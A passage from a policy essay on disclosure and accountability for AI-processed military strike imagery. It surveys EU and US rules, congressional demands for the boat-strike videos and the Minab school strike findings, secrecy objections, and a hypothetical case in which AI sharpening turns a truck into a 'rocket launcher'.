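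Human Rights Watch lists several reasons why people may not understand an AI system's output, including official secrecy, poor documentation and the way the model works. Disclosure can remove the secrecy, and good logs can make up for poor documentation. But a log entry of "launcher, 0.81" doesn't show why the model assigned that label, so a reviewer would also need to run the software on similar images.

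### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed labelling rules. Under Article 50, companies that supply image generators must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the picture is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The marking duty has an exception for standard editing that does not substantially alter the input. Investigators usually don't know what sharpening changed in a drone image, so they may be unable to tell whether the exception covers it.

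These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marking (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's own targeting software is outside the Act. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers AI used by a defence ministry's press office. The ministry could argue that publicly defending a strike is a defence purpose, but a critic could reply that the purpose is to persuade voters. Image generators on general sale must still mark their output, so a ministry's picture might carry a watermark even if the ministry had no duty to disclose its use of AI.

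The United States has several narrower rules. The defence law for fiscal 2024 told the Defense Media Activity, the Pentagon's media organisation, to teach staff about digital provenance and run a pilot programme for official photographs and videos released to the public. The pilot might put Content Credentials (signed provenance records) on some strike footage, but it doesn't require them on all of it.

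A much older Defense Department instruction, No. 5040.02, prohibits altering official images. It permits cropping and contrast adjustment, but not a crop or edit that misrepresents the event. The first boat-strike clip, which ended before the attack on the survivors, arguably broke that rule. The department could answer that in releasing a short clip of an explosion, it didn't claim to show what followed.

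The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's border for machine-made products is meant for a different audience. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know that human hands had not touched what they were looking at, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* quotes him calling the border a "living, breathing template". If the border marks only products that no person has touched, one that an analyst has corrected slightly might not carry it, even if AI drew most of the boxes. The border also doesn't show an error rate or the age of the database behind a label.

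American officials also have rules against hiding mistakes. Under its principles of information, the Pentagon will not classify or withhold information to protect the government "from criticism or embarrassment", as the Washington Examiner's *‘All the fight we cannot see’* notes. A 2009 executive order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or administrative error. But an official can usually give another reason, such as protecting a satellite, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is the real one.

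European human rights law comes closer to requiring an explanation of a particular strike. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to investigate certain killings by their forces. The investigation must allow enough public scrutiny to ensure accountability and must sufficiently involve the victims' families. In 2021 the court found Germany's investigation of the Kunduz bombing adequate. The duty often doesn't cover air strikes abroad, and it doesn't explicitly require a state to publish its footage.

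### The law on boat-strike videos

In December 2025, a compromise defence bill in the US Congress included a provision to withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until lawmakers received unedited video of all the boat strikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025). The videos would go to the armed services committees, not the public.

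Reports differ on what else the bill required. Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill* (2025) mentions the orders authorising the strikes. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint describes overdue quarterly reports about such orders, which might reveal much less than the orders themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the House passed the bill by 312 votes to 112, the Senate passed it by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December.

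Hegseth seems to have complied only in part. On 16 December he said members of both committees would see the full video of the 2 September attack the next day, but he again refused to distribute it more widely (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) attributed his partial compliance to the threat to his travel budget.

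That video showed one attack, but by mid-June 2026 the military had disclosed 64 strikes, which had killed at least 191 people. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee again asked for unedited video in its draft of the next defence bill and raised the threatened cut to 75%, according to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*. The repeated demand suggests that the committee had not received everything, although the new text may be meant for later strikes. Nobody has publicly shown whether Hegseth's office lost any money.

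Legislators also learn less from a private showing than from a copy. After watching a video once, they can describe what they saw, as Representative Himes and Senator Cotton did, but they can't ask an analyst to look for missing frames or measure how far a survivor was from the wreck. A future law could require the Pentagon to give the committees the original file, its hash, and the start and end times of the recording.

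### The demands for the Minab findings

The same Senate draft would withhold the travel money until the committee received the civilian harm investigation into the Minab school strike and three others from Yemen. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) described this as a sign of frustration in both parties. Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

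The 25 senators wanted a quicker answer, and in their letter of 13 July they gave Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, one week to provide the complete, unredacted investigation to Congress and an unclassified version fit for the public. They also asked for a briefing and a plan to prevent similar mistakes. They didn't mention AI or ask separately for imagery, so a report that summarised the images without attaching them might satisfy their request.

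Senator Tim Kaine asked more precise questions in another letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) and set a deadline of 14 August for answers. He asked how analysts formally report concerns about a target and how the military reviews the target afterwards. The answers would reveal little about any satellite or informant, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them.

The Pentagon replied to the senators' letter by saying that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Cooper had told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2016. If the target file contained an image, a dated copy would show whether planners had any evidence for Cooper's description.

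Officials have also considered classifying the inquiry, which would greatly limit access to it, according to an NBC News story reposted by Reader Supported News as *Pentagon*. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay secret until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By late November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still published nothing.

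In the meantime, the leaks conflict. Earlier press accounts described an internal report that said technology had not caused the misidentification. Bloomberg reported in September that the unreleased inquiry blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026). Both could be true if people created the wrong label and others failed to question it because software displayed it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which system the inquiry meant and what its users saw.

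The Pentagon's silence also makes it harder to establish what happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that nobody had established how many munitions hit the school or completed a list of the dead. It blamed the lack of information from the Pentagon and the Iranian government's political use of the attack. The Pentagon should know how many missiles it fired at the school, though Iran could help with the list of the dead.

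### What scholars and organisations have proposed

Few proposals directly address the images governments publish after a strike. Most concern AI in targeting or the use of lethal force in general, so a legislature would have to adapt them.

In a briefing for UN talks in June 2026, Human Rights Watch asks states for "immediate transparency" about the role of AI in their use of force. It wants all military AI systems to be traceable and suggests common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing operations afterwards. It also calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. A processing record would provide much of the traceability the group wants, but the briefing covers how armed forces choose targets, not how they later defend strikes.

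The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* similarly concentrates on keeping human control and judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. This helps determine what an officer needs to know about an image before a strike, but the paper offers less guidance on what a ministry should tell the public.

The UN talks followed General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025. Earlier international commitments on military AI mostly use the abstract language of "responsibility", as Human Rights Watch complains. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), one of the more specific, calls on states to develop military AI with documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit. A military auditor could have found the 2019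 remark about the school, but the declaration gives legislators and bereaved families no right to see the auditor's findings.

Lawyers have called for more disclosure about lethal force in general. Ben Emmerson, a British barrister and then a UN special rapporteur, argued in a 2014 report to the Human Rights Council that a state should investigate promptly whenever there is a plausible indication that a strike killed civilians, and then give a detailed public explanation. *Out of the Shadows* (2017), by the Columbia Law School Human Rights Clinic and the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies, recommends ways to make the use of lethal force more transparent. Neither report is about AI-processed imagery, but an explanation that relied on such imagery would be incomplete if it didn't mention the processing.

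The *Tshwane Principles* (2013), which civil society groups and academics drafted after consulting officials and other experts, would forbid states from citing national security to withhold information about serious violations of IHL. But nobody outside the government may know that a strike was a violation until they have seen the footage, and the government can keep the footage secret by maintaining that there was no violation. An independent reviewer would therefore have to see the footage first to determine whether the rule applies.

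Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, suggested in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies and foreign allies can sometimes check a secretive government because they know things the public doesn't. For example, a satellite operator could confirm that it supplied an image on a certain date. But Planet complied with the government's request to withhold its images of Iran, which shows how limited that check can be when the government is the largest customer.

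The proposal closest to strike imagery is Dashti's for the International Criminal Court. It would require anyone relying on an image to explain its origin and any known use of AI. Dashti designed it for trials, but a parliamentary committee could ask a defence minister for the same information.

Press bodies have mostly written rules for journalists. Reporters Without Borders' *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023) calls on news organisations to be open about their use of AI and to keep authentic and synthetic content clearly separate. The Foreign Press Association addressed strike imagery directly when it complained about the altered picture of Ali Shoeib, but it did not set out what the army should release with a real picture.

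### Secrecy objections and possible replies

Releasing an original image can reveal how good the sensor is. On 30 August 2019, President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad. Amateur satellite-watchers soon used the shadows and viewing angle to match it to an American spy satellite, USA 224, and estimated that the satellite could show details about 10 centimetres across. An adversary could use such an estimate to decide how carefully to camouflage a missile.

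States usually respond by publishing a coarser copy of the image. The ministry should make this copy by averaging neighbouring pixels rather than using an AI tool, which might add detail again. On the same day, it could publish a hash of the secret original, which would let a reviewer check the file later without revealing anything useful about the picture. The ministry could instead publish a commercial image of the same place, as NATO did in August 2014 to show Russian artillery inside Ukraine. A commercial image can confirm that a launcher was there, but it isn't the image the commander relied on.

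Informants and intercepts are harder to protect. A photograph taken from a particular balcony may identify the person who lives there, even at a lower resolution. The state has a strong case for showing such evidence only to a cleared reviewer, who could report how many sources there were and whether they were independent.

Recent images can also help an enemy, which was the concern behind Planet's limits on its images of Iran. Delaying their release removes much of this risk for vehicles and troops, but less of it for fixed targets. The state should announce a release date or a specific condition for release, such as the end of the operation, because a delay without either can last indefinitely.

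The boat-strike footage shows how to test a claim of secrecy. Hegseth called the full video top secret, but the administration had already published part of the same recording on the day of the attack, which revealed roughly how sharp the camera was. The remaining minutes might still expose tactics, such as how long aircraft stay over a target. That is a reason to cut or blur particular passages, but it doesn't explain why the administration withheld the second explosion after releasing the first.

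A disclosure rule might also slow the armed forces down after a strike, when someone has to find the files, remove sensitive details and answer questions. It needn't delay the strike, because logging software can record each label and processing step automatically. The Intercept (2026) reported that CENTCOM's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Cooper had told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Reviews will be slow with so few staff, but the Pentagon reduced the team itself, so it can hardly treat the shortage as an unavoidable reason for secrecy.

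Labels can make a picture seem more trustworthy than it is. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If a ministry marks some strike images "AI-enhanced", viewers may assume the rest are untouched. Labeling the others "no AI processing" would help only if somebody checked the claim. A seal reading "authenticated" would be worse, since many people would take it to mean the target was lawful.

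Labeling an image as AI-enhanced can also help people dismiss a genuine picture, which is another reason to publish the unenhanced frame beside the enhanced one.

Independent review answers several of these objections, but only if the state keeps the files. In January 2025, a Dutch commission reported on a 2015 air strike in Hawija, Iraq, that had killed at least 70 civilians. Weeks later, the defence ministry found a video of the strike that it had believed lost. Requiring states to preserve such recordings from the day of the strike onward would expose no secrets, and the other duties may be worthless without this requirement.

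A reviewer also needs the right to publish conclusions without the ministry's approval. Otherwise, the government could release a favourable review and classify an unfavourable one. The ministry could still ask for specific deletions, and the reviewer could say how many the ministry had requested.

### One strike image and four audiences

In a hypothetical case, an air force bombs a factory yard at 14:26 and kills four people in the house next door. That evening, the defence ministry posts a sharp drone picture of the yard. It shows a vehicle with a row of launch tubes, marked with a red box and the words "rocket launcher".

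The drone recorded the frame at 14:00 with pixels 20 centimetres wide. An AI tool sharpened it by replacing each pixel with 16 smaller ones, each 5 centimetres wide. The gaps between the tubes are about 10 centimetres wide, half an original pixel, so the recording couldn't reliably show them. Targeting software had labelled the vehicle "truck" in the original frame and "rocket launcher" in the sharpened one. The officer who approved the strike saw only the sharpened frame. An informant had also reported a launcher in the yard the previous night.

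At 14:09, the vehicle drove away.

If the ministry only labels the picture "AI-enhanced", the public learns that it is not the original, but most people will still see a launcher. A coarser copy of the original would help more. The vehicle, 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, covers 500 pixels in the original. Averaging blocks of five by five pixels would reduce that to 20, enough to show a long object in the yard without revealing how sharp the drone's images really are.

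| Audience | What it receives | What it would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The notice, the coarser frame and the time of recording | A long vehicle was in the yard 26 minutes before the strike | Whether it was a launcher, or was still there |
| Legislators | The full recording and a classified briefing | The vehicle left 17 minutes before the strike | Whether the officer knew that it had left |
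| Court | The officer's screen, the software log and the target file | The label changed after sharpening, and the officer never saw the first one | How reliable the informant was, if the state kept that file secret |
| Cleared reviewer | All of this, the informant's file and the software | The number of tubes changes each time the tool runs, and the informant had been right before | What the officer was thinking |

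The picture is authentic in the narrow sense that a drone recorded a real vehicle in that yard, but it is poor evidence for bombing the yard at 14:26. Legislators could see this by watching the recording, without knowing anything about AI. The court would need the log to decide whether the officer's belief was reasonable, and would have to find out why nobody looked at the yard again before firing.

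The reviewer could then publish something like this:

> The original recording shows a vehicle about 8 metres long but does not show launch tubes. The vehicle left the yard 17 minutes before the strike. I have seen other evidence that a launcher was there the previous night.

The statement doesn't reveal the drone's resolution or the informant's name. Its last sentence might still be dangerous if only a few people could have seen the yard that night. In that case, the ministry could reasonably ask the reviewer to delete that sentence, but would have no comparable reason to remove the other three.
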